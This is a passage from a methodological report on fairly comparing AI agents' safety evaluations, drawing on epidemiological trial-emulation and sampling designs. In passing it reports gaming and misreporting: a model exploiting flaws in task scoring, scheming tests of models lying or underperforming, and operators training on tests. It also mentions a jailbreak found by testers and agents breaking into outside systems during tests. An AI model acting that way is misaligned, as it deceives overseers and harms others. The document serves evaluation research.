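Internal testing can produce the same bias. Suppose both operators build many versions of their agents, half of which fail 2% of tests and half of which fail 10%. J's operator keeps only the versions that get through 50 internal tests without a failure, while K's operator reports on every version it builds. J's surviving versions will fail about 2.1% of new tests on average, and K's versions will fail 6%.

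This difference is real for a buyer if K's operator sells every version. But it comes entirely from the screening, so it isn't evidence that J's operator has better training methods. K's operator could get the same result by screening its own versions.

The 50 internal tests are J's immortal time, because a version that failed one of them would not be in the comparison. If J's operator adds them to 100 new tests, the average failure rate falls from 2.1% to 1.4%.

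### Patches

Pooling an agent's test results from before and after a patch gives a failure rate that may describe neither version. Suppose agent J obeys hidden instructions in 12% of tests before a patch and 3% afterwards, while agent K stays at 6%. The patched J, which is the version customers can buy, fails half as often as K. But if J's operator ran 700 tests before the patch and 300 after it, J's pooled rate is 9.3% and K looks safer. With 200 tests before and 800 after, J's pooled rate is 4.8% and J looks only slightly safer.

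Medical researchers face a related problem when they emulate a series of trials with different starting dates and pool the results. Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues (2026) argue in *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* that researchers should first decide how much weight each trial gets and which population the average describes. Weighting J's two versions equally would give 7.5%, and weighting them by the number of tests gives 9.3% in the first case above, but neither figure answers the buyer's question.

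*Comparing causal estimands from sequential nested versus single point target trials* (Wiener, Latour and colleagues, 2026) simulates a liver drug that worked less well in severe disease, and lets untreated patients enter again a year later. Severe cases made up 25% of a single trial, but up to 70% of the treated entries in one of the repeated designs. Even after correction for confounding, the pooled result differed from the single trial's until the researchers reweighted it to the original mix of severity. With agents, the remedy is simpler if operators label every run with the agent's version, because the analyst can then use only runs of the current version.

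Using the current version isn't enough if its operator has already seen the tests. Suppose J's operator runs 1,000 tests, finds 80 failures, trains J not to repeat them, and runs the same tests again without a single failure. K's operator reports 60 failures in its first 1,000 tests. J appears perfect, but if the training carries over only slightly to other web pages, J might still fail 7% of new tests, one percentage point more than K. The improved J is a legitimate product to compare, but an evaluation that starts after the repair shouldn't reuse the tests that guided the repair. In the target trial, both operators freeze their agents before anyone draws the tests.

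The medical counterpart is a study that drops the first part of follow-up for some patients and so misses any early harm. *Target Trial Emulation Potential and Pitfalls* (Hubbard, 2024) uses Covid vaccines to show how the error depends on the starting date. If researchers define the vaccinated group by the second dose but start counting at the first, the time between doses is immortal time. If they assign people at the first dose but start counting at the second, they lose everyone who never got a second dose.

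Patches also reach customers at different times. Suppose an analyst uses incident records to compare customers who install a patch within 30 days with customers who never install it. If a customer's agent leaks data on day 10, before the customer has installed the patch, that customer still fits both descriptions. Counting the leak only against those who never install the patch would make the patch look better than it is. Hernán and Robins suggest making two copies of such a record, one under each strategy, and dropping a copy once the customer's behaviour no longer fits its strategy. The leak then counts against both strategies. Customers who install the patch may differ from those who don't, so the analyst also has to reweight the remaining copies.

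### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses without assigning treatments, found about 39% fewer major coronary events among women taking hormones than among women who had never taken them. The Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial, then found a 29% higher rate of coronary heart disease among women assigned to oestrogen plus progestin.

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the nurses' data as a sequence of trials. Each compared eligible women who had just started oestrogen plus progestin with eligible women who hadn't. Those who started had 1.42 times the rate of heart disease in the first two years (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 times the rate over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18). The apparent protection had largely disappeared, and the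 early estimate pointed towards harm, as in the randomised trial.

The earlier comparison of current users with women who had never used hormones may have missed that early harm because, as Hernán and Robins explain, some of the women most susceptible to it would have left the group of current users before the comparison began. Hernán, Alonso and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement with the trial could be largely due to differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause. The ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others, although a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.08).

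This is the best-known success of the method, but it is fairly weak evidence. The confidence intervals are wide, and the researchers already knew the result of the trial they were trying to match.

### Thirty-two trials

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports a larger test. The team imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims, matched patients on more than 100 characteristics, and registered every protocol before the analysis. Two of the trials were still running, so nobody knew their results, which later agreed with the emulations.

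| | Correlation with trial results (95% interval) | Same conclusion on statistical significance | Estimate inside the trial's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 trials | 0.82 (0.64 to 0.91) | 75% | 66% |
| 16 close emulations | 0.93 (0.79 to 0.97) | 94% | 88% |
| 16 less close emulations | 0.53 (0.00 to 0.83) | 56% | 50% |

The researchers chose trials that seemed reproducible with claims data, so these figures probably make the method look better than it is. They also divided the emulations into close and less close ones afterwards, though the division is consistent with what went wrong in particular cases.

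Two trials of drugs that prevent blood clots started treatment in hospital. Claims data don't record drugs given there, so emulations of the trials had to start when patients filled their first prescription after discharge. This left out anyone who had died in hospital and missed the drugs' early benefit. The trials found hazard ratios (the rate of events on one drug divided by the rate on the other) of 0.81 and 0.84, while the emulations found 0.88 and 0.92, closer to no effect. Starting to track an AI agent only after its early failures could hide a difference in the same way.

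The worst disagreement was over IMPACT, a trial in chronic lung disease. The trial's hazard ratio was 0.85, in favour of the drug, and the emulation's was 1.13, against it. Patients had to stop their existing treatment when they joined the trial, which may have made some of them temporarily worse. The researchers couldn't reproduce this with claims data.

Negative controls didn't reveal the problem. In the IMPACT emulation, the drug had no clear effect on pneumonia, as the researchers expected. Across the whole project, 29 of 35 negative controls gave the expected result, and five of the six exceptions came from emulations that agreed well with their trials. Testing one agent at two operators could miss a problem in the same way.

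The emulations were about right on average, but the spread of the differences implies that a single emulated ratio could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. That error is roughly as large as the corrected ratio of 1.55 between agents B and A, and it arose even though the medical researchers had dated records of every prescription. Yang and colleagues advise against using outside data if time zero is unclear or nobody has validated the outcomes. An analyst who followed this advice would reject any pair of operator reports that lacked version numbers, dates or a checked scoring rule.

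### The TARGET statement

Researchers who claim to emulate a trial often don't describe it. Hansford (2023) reviewed 200 such studies and found that 57% did not describe the protocol of the target trial and its emulation. In response, a group of specialists drew up a 21-item checklist, the TARGET statement of 2025, which Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, set out. They ask researchers to:

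- state in the abstract that the study uses observational data, and avoid phrases such as "emulated trial" that could make readers think it was randomised;
- describe each part of the target trial, and how they imitated it with the data, including the assumptions and the analysis plan;
- report how many people they assessed, how many were eligible and how many went into each group, preferably in a flow diagram;
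- report missing data, the size and precision of each effect, and how the results change under other assumptions;
- discuss where the emulation differs from the trial and whether unmeasured confounding is plausible.

The remaining items cover matters such as registration, access to data and code, funding and conflicts of interest. The checklist is for reporting and doesn't measure quality, so a study can satisfy all 21 items and still be badly biased.

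The flow diagram would be especially useful for comparing agents. It would start with the number of tests an operator considered, then show how many the operator ran, discarded and published. This would make selective disclosure much harder to hide, provided that the operator honestly reported how many tests it had considered.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

Even if everything else goes well, the emulation still differs from the target trial in how people come to be treated, which *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* calls the "only unavoidable difference". The emulation therefore needs detailed data on whatever influenced the choice of treatment, just as reweighting by propensity scores does. If J's operator never wrote down its reasons for choosing tests, an analyst can describe the random assignment perfectly and still be unable to imitate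 it. Confounding by indication then remains, and the analyst has to rely on a sensitivity analysis.

Some epidemiologists think the name "target trial emulation" overstates what the method can do. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, credits the approach with preventing avoidable design errors but points out that observational data can't reproduce random assignment or blinding. Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, argues that when confounding is intractable, other kinds of observational study may be more valid. Yang and colleagues would let a registered emulation support a randomised trial. Where no trial exists, they would treat the emulation's results as hypotheses to confirm.

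Hernán and Robins describe a check that may reveal confounding. Besides comparing women who start hormones with women who don't, researchers can compare users who stop with users who continue. If both starting and stopping seem to reduce the risk, at least one of the comparisons is confounded. An analyst with usage records could similarly examine customers who switch from J to K and those who switch from K to J. If incidents fall after both kinds of switch, the likely explanation is that customers tend to switch after a bad month.

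Writing the protocol also shows which data are missing, and Hernán and Robins see this as a reason to write it before data collection whenever researchers can influence what gets recorded. Operators could record their reason for choosing each test when they choose it. This would take very little effort, and the reasons may be impossible to reconstruct a year later.

### Protocols revised after seeing the data

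Researchers usually revise their protocol as they work, changing the question when they discover that an outcome is missing or that hardly anyone took one of the treatments. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (Stensrud, 2026) shows when such changes make the results look more certain than they are.

Some changes to the plan do no harm. If researchers wanted to study quality of life but nobody had measured it in a usable form, they can switch to deaths, and their 95% confidence intervals will still contain the true value 95% of the time, provided that deaths were the only fallback they had planned. But if they try 16 equally valid statistical models and report the one with the smallest standard error, the intervals contain the true value only about 93.4% of the time with 200 patients in each group. In another example, using a simpler, slightly biased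 model whenever its estimate is close to the full model's lowers this to 90.1%.

Stensrud also shows that if researchers would choose the same protocol in at least 99% of possible samples, a 95% interval still contains the true value at least 94% of the time. The risk is greater when several protocols are almost equally attractive and the choice between them depends on chance.

Registering the original protocol and reporting every change makes the process more transparent, but it doesn't correct the intervals. Stensrud proposes splitting the data at random before anyone looks at them, then using one part to settle the protocol and the other to estimate the effect. In studies of more than 1,000 people, 10–20% of the data is probably enough to settle the protocol. Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise, which is a serious drawback in a small study.

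An analyst comparing J and K should put whole tasks into one part or the other, because ten hidden instructions on the same shopping page are not independent tests. Splitting doesn't remove any confounding or stop the analyst from picking the question on which J does best. Stensrud acknowledges that it also protects less well when researchers already know something about the results. Anyone who compares two published reports has usually seen both failure rates before writing the protocol.

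## Assigning tests so that agents can be compared

Sensitivity analysis and trial emulation are for analysts who get the results after the operators have chosen the tests. If the tests have not yet been assigned, a good design prevents much of the bias that non-random assignment causes. The simplest is a crossed design, in which every agent takes every test.

In the example of agents A and B, the operators ran 2,000 tests in total. Suppose both agents had instead taken the same 1,000 tests, 550 easy and 450 hard. A would fail about 10.1% of them and B about 15.7%, and these rates could be compared without reweighting. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead of 5.6 points would run from about 2.8 to 8.4, compared with 1.2 to 10.0 after reweighting the operators' results. The interval would be narrower with the same number of runs because B would take 450 hard tests instead of 100. It would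 be narrower still if the two agents tended to fail the same tests.

Readers can't safely piece together a crossed table from separate reports. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. So a crossed comparison needs one evaluator, or several who follow the same protocol.

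### The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Many of the tests were conversations, though some gave the models tools and a longer task. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models.

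| Test and its owner | Main result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret (OpenAI) | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores | The test was too easy to separate them |
| Conflicts between system and user instructions (OpenAI) | Both Claude models did slightly better than o3 | Testers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models |
| Jailbreaks: 60 questions, each in about 20 versions (OpenAI) | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | Most of the gap seems to come from grading errors |
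| Cooperation with misuse (Anthropic) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to help than o3 or the Claude models | Claude models did much of the scoring |

The test of conflicting instructions is an example of a scenario collection taken from the failures of one developer's models. Human testers had looked for prompts that worked against particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed those prompts to the Claude models. OpenAI says the Claude models' good results were therefore to be expected, since those models may have other weaknesses that nobody was looking for.

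The jailbreak test, which used prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, had a different problem. OpenAI's automatic grader often marked responses as failures when they redirected the request safely instead of refusing bluntly. This happened with every model, but more often with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. So using the same prompts and grader for every model didn't guarantee equal treatment.

Anthropic's tests may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Most used a text-based set-up that didn't follow OpenAI's recommendations for its models. Some depended on writing the opening of a model's answer for it, which outside users can't do with OpenAI's models. Even so, Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 in most respects. That result is fairly convincing because the set-up was likely biased in favour of Opus 4.

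The tests of scheming, in which a model might lie or deliberately underperform, come closer to tests of agents. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, these tests used 13 scenarios from the evaluator Apollo Research, and every model's average scheming rate was below 25%. OpenAI found the lowest rates for o3 and Sonnet 4, but every model did unusually well or badly on some scenarios. The article describes the exercise as a study of what the models tend to do, and warns against sweeping conclusions.

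Each company chose the tests that it ran. To see how much this matters, suppose the operators of agents P and Q hold a similar exchange, with these failure rates:

| | P's operator's tests | Q's operator's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 16% | 9% |
| Agent Q | 13% | 14% |

P does 3 points worse than Q on the tests from P's operator and 5 points better on the tests from Q's operator. If each operator's tests are biased against its own agent by the same amount, the biases cancel in the average, so P is 1 point safer than Q and each bias is 4 points. But the results fit equally well if P is 3 points safer, with a bias of 6 points against P in the tests from P's operator and 2 points against Q in the tests from Q's operator. A shared set of tests from a third party would help to distinguish these explanations.

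An exchange is still much better than two separate reports, and it widens the range of tests. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single research team can explore all the useful scenarios. Exchanges also seem practical, since OpenAI found Anthropic's models straightforward to test. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the companies later came close to another agreement, but they don't seem to have published a second set of results.

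### Whose harness?

If evaluators give all agents the same tests, they still have to decide whether to give them the same harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing the harness based on the claim being made. To find out what a system can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest harness that a capable user would reasonably use. To claim that one system outperforms another under the same conditions, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. If each system has its own optimised harness, evaluators should state that they are comparing whole systems.

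A shared harness can understate what an agent can do. On OpenAI's cybersecurity exercises, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness periodically condensed the model's earlier work, which kept important details available during a long task. A harness without that feature would make GPT-5.5 look weaker than the product a customer would use. A low limit on tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) can also understate an agent's ability. OpenAI cites an AISI test in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit.

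For coding agents, the playbook suggests that an open-source harness such as Codex CLI could serve as the common harness. OpenAI makes Codex and asks evaluators to include it when they test OpenAI's models. If those models work best in Codex, rivals might reasonably prefer a harness made by someone else.

The playbook is mainly about capability, and a footnote leaves open how evaluators should test for misaligned behaviour. In safety tests, an unsuitable harness could shift the failure rate in either direction. If the harness makes an agent keep losing track of its task, the agent may never reach the point where it could do harm, so it looks safer than it is. An agent that normally asks permission before deleting files will look more dangerous in a harness that removes the permission step.

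METR, a nonprofit evaluator, provides an example of a common set-up for measuring capability. It estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. OpenAI reports that METR uses the same tasks, scoring and statistical method for all the agents in a batch, along with a few reusable harnesses. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it retested models under the new conditions so that a change in the measurement wouldn't be mistaken for a change in the models.

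METR also has to check how the agents got their results. GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR discounted successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tasks or their scoring.

Evaluators can use both kinds of harness if they have the resources. Suppose agent P fails 5% of tests in its own harness and 9% in a shared one, while agent Q fails 8% in its own and 7% in the shared one. A company buying the finished product should prefer P. A company that wants only the underlying model for its own software learns more from the shared harness, where Q did slightly better. But it should test both models in that software before deciding, because the same harness helped one model and hurt another in Gringras's experiment.

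### Random draws from a test bank

Running every test on every agent may cost too much. An evaluator with a large bank of tests can instead draw some at random and give the same ones to every agent. This keeps the design crossed, and the selected tests differ from the full bank only by chance.

Sometimes each agent needs a separate draw of tests, for example because the first operator might pass the tests on to the next. The agents' test mixes will then differ slightly by chance. If 45% of the bank is hard and each agent takes 1,000 tests, each agent's share of hard tests will usually be within about 3 points of 45%. Separate draws also make the comparison less precise than giving both agents the same tests. If two agents' results on the same test have a correlation of 0.3 and similar variances, sharing the tests reduces the variance of the gap between their average scores by 30%.

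With small samples, it's better to use a stratified draw, which divides the bank into groups and takes a fixed number of tests from each. For an agent like B that takes 50 tests, stratifying by difficulty reduces the standard error of its failure rate only from about 5.1 points to 4.8. Stratifying helps more with rare but important tests. If 2% of the bank concerns attacks on medical equipment, a simple random draw of 50 tests has a 36% chance of including none of them. A stratified draw can include ten, and the evaluator can give them a combined weight of 2% in the overall rate.

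Mistakes in sorting the tests into easy and hard won't bias the comparison as long as both agents' tests are drawn from the groups by the same random procedure. If operators choose the tests instead, reweighting the results afterward won't remove any difference in difficulty that nobody recorded.

### Seven agents and seven test sets

A test set may require special equipment or several days of an expert's time, so only a few agents can take it. A balanced incomplete block design assigns agents to sets so that every pair of agents has the same number of sets in common. Statisticians developed these designs for farm trials in the 1930s, and the American national school assessment has used them to give each pupil only part of a large pool of questions. This report proposes using them for safety tests by analogy.

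With seven agents and seven test sets, a fully crossed design requires 49 runs, one for each agent on each set. In the design below, each agent takes only three sets, so it requires 21 runs. The figures are invented failure rates, in per cent.

| Agent | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Set 6 | Set 7 | Raw average | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 7 | | 13 | | | | 11.0 | 7 |
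| 2 | | 13 | 9 | | 9 | | | 10.3 | 13 |
| 3 | | | 6 | 16 | | 8 | | 10.0 | 10 |
| 4 | | | | 16 | 6 | | 8 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 16 | | | | 6 | 8 | | 10.0 | 10 |
| 6 | | 10 | | | | 8 | 8 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 7 | 16 | | 6 | | | | 8 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Set average | 15 | 10 | 7 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 8 | | |

Every pair of agents shares exactly one set. For example, agent 1 shares set 1 with agents 5 and 7, set 2 with agents 2 and 6, and set 4 with agents 3 and 4.

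Agent 1 has the highest raw average, but two of its three sets were the hardest ones. To adjust for this, an analyst compares each agent with the average on the sets it took:

$$\hat a_i=\frac{3}{7}\sum_{j\in S_i}\left(y_{ij}-\bar y_j\right)$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s failure rate on set $j$, $\bar y_j$ is the average failure rate on that set, and $S_i$ is the three sets that agent $i$ took. Agent 1 was 2, 3 and 2 points below average on its sets, for a total of −7. Multiplying by 3/7 gives −3, so its adjusted failure rate is 3 points below the overall average of 10%, or 7%, which makes it the safest of the seven agents. Agent 2 was 3, 2 and 2 points above average, so its adjusted rate is 13%.

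The factor of 3/7 is needed because each set average includes the agent itself. If the agent's true difference from the average of all seven agents is $a$, its expected distance from the set average on each set is $2a/3$ minus a third of the sum of the other two agents' differences. Over its three sets, the agent is compared with each of the other six agents once. Their differences add up to $-a$, because all seven differences add up to zero. The agent's three expected distances therefore add up to $2a + a/3 = 7a/3$, and multiplying by 3/7 gives $a$.

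The next table shows the margin of error when estimating the gap between two agents' average failure rates over all seven sets, if each set has 100 tests and failure rates are around 10%. The last column also assumes that each agent has particular strengths and weaknesses, which shift its failure rate on each set with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

| Design | Runs of a set | 95% margin, no particular weaknesses | 95% margin, with particular weaknesses |
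|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent takes all seven sets | 49 | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Every agent takes the same three sets, drawn at random | 21 | 4.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Balanced design | 21 | 5.4 points | 8.0 points |

The balanced design saves 57% of the runs, but even without particular weaknesses its margin is about 1.7 times as wide as the full design's. It is also less precise than giving every agent the same three sets. An evaluator who only wants to rank the agents, and can run any set seven times, would therefore do better to give every agent the same three. The balanced design is useful when each set can be run only three times, or when the evaluator wants some results from all seven. It also prevents any operator from seeing more than three of the sets.

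An agent's particular weakness on some tests is the kind of interaction that item response models handle poorly. Suppose agent 1 has an unusual problem that adds 7 points to its failure rate on set 4. This reduces its true advantage over the average agent, across all seven sets, from 3 points to about 2. The formula estimates the advantage at only 1 point, and makes agents 3 and 4, which also took set 4, look a point safer than they are. If agent 1 had not taken set 4, nobody would have known about the problem.

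Making the sets alike reduces this error, but running more tests within each set doesn't. If set 1 contains only coding tests and set 2 only email tests, an agent that handles email badly will do much worse if it is given set 2. If every set is a stratified random sample of the whole bank, the same weakness will affect results on all of them about equally. The evaluator should also assign the rows of the table to agents at random, since an operator that could choose would pick the row whose three sets suit its agent.

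### Who should assign the tests?

An operator that controls a random draw can repeat it until the result suits its agent. An outside evaluator that makes the draw but depends on the operator for its next contract may be reluctant to find much wrong with the agent.

The best-known experiment on this problem tested pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 of these factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second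 year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

This is strong evidence for the whole package, because the researchers chose at random which factories got it. But we can't tell from it how much randomly assigning auditors contributed, since the same factories also got central payment and repeat measurements. Perhaps auditors became honest only because somebody might check their work. The bonus for accuracy began a year later, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect, because by then the auditors had also spent a year getting used to the new system. To separate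 assignment, payment and checking, the researchers would have needed eight groups of factories, one for each combination, with about 59 factories in each.

The trial in Gujarat changed who took the measurements, but the auditors measured fixed pollutants against fixed limits. An evaluator of AI agents usually also decides what to measure. Even an honest evaluator who is randomly assigned and centrally paid might give the hardest tests to the agent they distrust. AI evaluation therefore needs rules for assigning tests as well as evaluators.

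### Who decides at present

International guidance mostly leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. *Best Practice* tells outside evaluators to decide what they want to measure, survey the public benchmarks, and document why the ones they select are suitable. It says that evaluators should always score different models' outputs by the same criteria, but may need different prompts to get each model's best performance.

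The guidance doesn't discuss assigning tests to models at random. It covers automated tests, mainly of capability, and excludes tests of agents, of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, which are the tests that matter most for comparing agents' safety. The network does say that many of its recommendations also apply to agents.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks, gives operators less control. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight open-weight language models, which anyone can download. MLCommons ranked the eligible models on one hosting service by downloads in the previous month and took the most popular from each company within two size classes. Ten models qualified, but two were dropped when the hosting service changed what it offered.

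Every model received the same 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, first in plain form and then disguised by jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% for the plain requests to 18.7% for the disguised ones. MLCommons gave the developers 14 days' notice. They could stop publication only if their licence prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

The benchmark is a good example of a crossed design, but it covers only single answers from models without tools. Its automatic grader is also a weak point. In a check against human judgements, it marked 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the grader would then have reported at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, and it reported only 18.7%. Its accuracy must therefore vary a lot between sets of responses. Maple and colleagues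 acknowledge that it may also vary between models, which could favour one model over another even though all of them took the same tests.

Companies' agreements with outside assessors deal more with access to models than with comparing them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Jingnan Huo, NPR, September 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the evaluators' independence. After its models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with it, for an initial eight weeks.

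Anthropic and METR can extend that agreement if both want to. METR also evaluates OpenAI's models. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research have used reasoning traces (records of a model's intermediate reasoning) to evaluate its models since GPT-5.

Assessors with this kind of access can discover things that no shared test would reveal. But however independent the assessors are, their reports can't be used to compare the agents if each company agrees a different scope with them, or if one company lets them publish details that another withholds. METR works with both companies, so it is well placed to give their agents the same tests, if the companies allow it and let it publish the results side by side.

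An industry body could require all its members to take the same tests. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who compared the body to the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies plan to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Members would have an interest in which tests the body chose, so outsiders would have more reason to trust it if the staff who assigned tests didn't depend on any one member for their budget or their jobs.

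### Sealed tests and advance registration

Operators can train their agents on any test they have seen, so whoever assigns the tests has a reason to keep them secret until the agents can no longer be changed. MLCommons keeps its jailbreaks and its grader's prompts and component models secret. It began with open-weight models partly because it could run them without giving its prompts to their developers.

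This is harder with most commercial agents because they run on their operators' own computers, where the operators can usually read any test the agents take. A contract can forbid this, but it is safer to treat every test as public once an agent has taken it and to draw new ones for the next round. All the agents in a comparison should also take the tests within a few days of each other, before anyone can use the tests for training.

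Keeping tests secret makes it harder for outsiders to notice bad ones. MLCommons deals with this by publishing its methods and error rates and letting authorised reviewers see the rest. An evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret tests before using them. When it later released the tests, anyone could check that they were the original ones.

Advance registration limits the evaluator as well as the operator. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it best practice to document, review and approve the experiments, and a draft of the report, before work on the model begins. For a comparison between agents, the registered plan should include:

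- the agents and their versions, and how the evaluator selected them;
- the test bank, its groups and the weight of each group;
- the random procedure that assigns the tests;
- the harness, the budget and the number of attempts;
- the scoring rule, including how it treats refusals and crashes;
- the conditions for replacing a broken test.

The evaluator should then publish an outcome for every assigned test, even if the agent crashed or the operator withdrew it. A plan alone won't prevent selective disclosure, but a reader who knows that an agent was assigned 1,000 tests will notice if the report covers only 900. Worst-case bounds would then put the agent's failure rate within a range of 10 percentage points.

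Plans also need to allow for mistakes. MLCommons had intended to exclude any model that it used to create the jailbreaks, but found after the tests that one of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, had helped to produce an attack. It kept the results, disclosed the problem and calculated that leaving out the attack wouldn't change the model's grade. It also dropped one of its 12 attacks for all the models because the grader couldn't score it properly. These changes to the plan do little harm to the comparison because readers know about them and MLCommons didn't make them to suit a particular model. Evaluators can make it easier to believe that they aren't favoring an agent by deciding whether a test is broken before they find out which agents failed it.

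Publishing every result can be dangerous if it tells attackers which methods work against which agent. MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each model, but gives results for each kind of harm only as averages over all eight models. It wants to publish more detail once it can attach a proper margin of error. An evaluator worried about helping attackers could give each test a code number and publish the outcomes without the contents. For very dangerous capabilities, even this may reveal too much, so only authorised reviewers should see the individual results.

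### A common core with targeted extras

A fixed set of tests can miss an agent's worst weaknesses. AISI's expert testers found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. According to OpenAI, the testers built a harness that carried the jailbreak from one step of the conversation to the next. Nobody could have written that attack into a common test in advance, and using it unchanged on a rival would probably be a poor measure of how well the rival resists attacks designed for it.

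Evaluators can keep both kinds of evidence by giving every agent a common core of tests, which they use for the comparison, and adding tests for whatever looks suspicious in a particular agent. The added tests show what else might go wrong with that agent, and its operator and customers need to know about any failures they reveal.

Results from the core tests and the extra tests must be kept separate. Suppose agent S fails 60 of 1,000 core tests and agent T fails 80. Evaluators suspect S, so they give it an extra 300 difficult tests, and it fails 45 of them. If they pool the results, S fails 8.1% of its tests and T fails 8.0%, so S's lead disappears. The correct comparison uses only the core failure rates, 6% for S and 8% for T, and the 45 extra failures belong in S's own report.

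This arrangement addresses part of the argument for tiered testing. Expensive tests can still go mainly to the agents that cause most concern, but the core has to include some hard tests, or nobody will know how the other agents would have done on them. In the earlier example, where tiered testing reversed the ranking, the suspected agent was 8 points safer on hard tests (12% against 20%). If both agents took the same 200 hard tests, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 15 points, which is just enough to correct the ranking.

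Some hard tests are too expensive to give to every agent. An evaluator could instead give them to a random sample of the agents below the capability threshold, say, one in five. Two particular agents couldn't be compared if either was not selected, but the results would show how agents below the threshold behave as a group, with each selected agent counted as five. The evaluator would know the exact probability of selection because it had set it, whereas analysts have to estimate propensity scores from operators' choices.

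The cost of the core depends on how small a difference it has to detect. If two agents fail about 10% and 15% of tests, running 500 core tests on each gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points on the difference, and halving that margin takes 2,000 tests per agent. For the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, that means 15,000 or 60,000 runs. Automatic tests may be affordable on that scale, but tests that need a human expert for each run almost certainly aren't. The core also shouldn't include tests as risky as the one that led to the July 2026 incident. Evaluators should reserve such tests for agents where the need justifies the risk, and accept that they can't use the results to rank those agents against agents that didn't take the tests.
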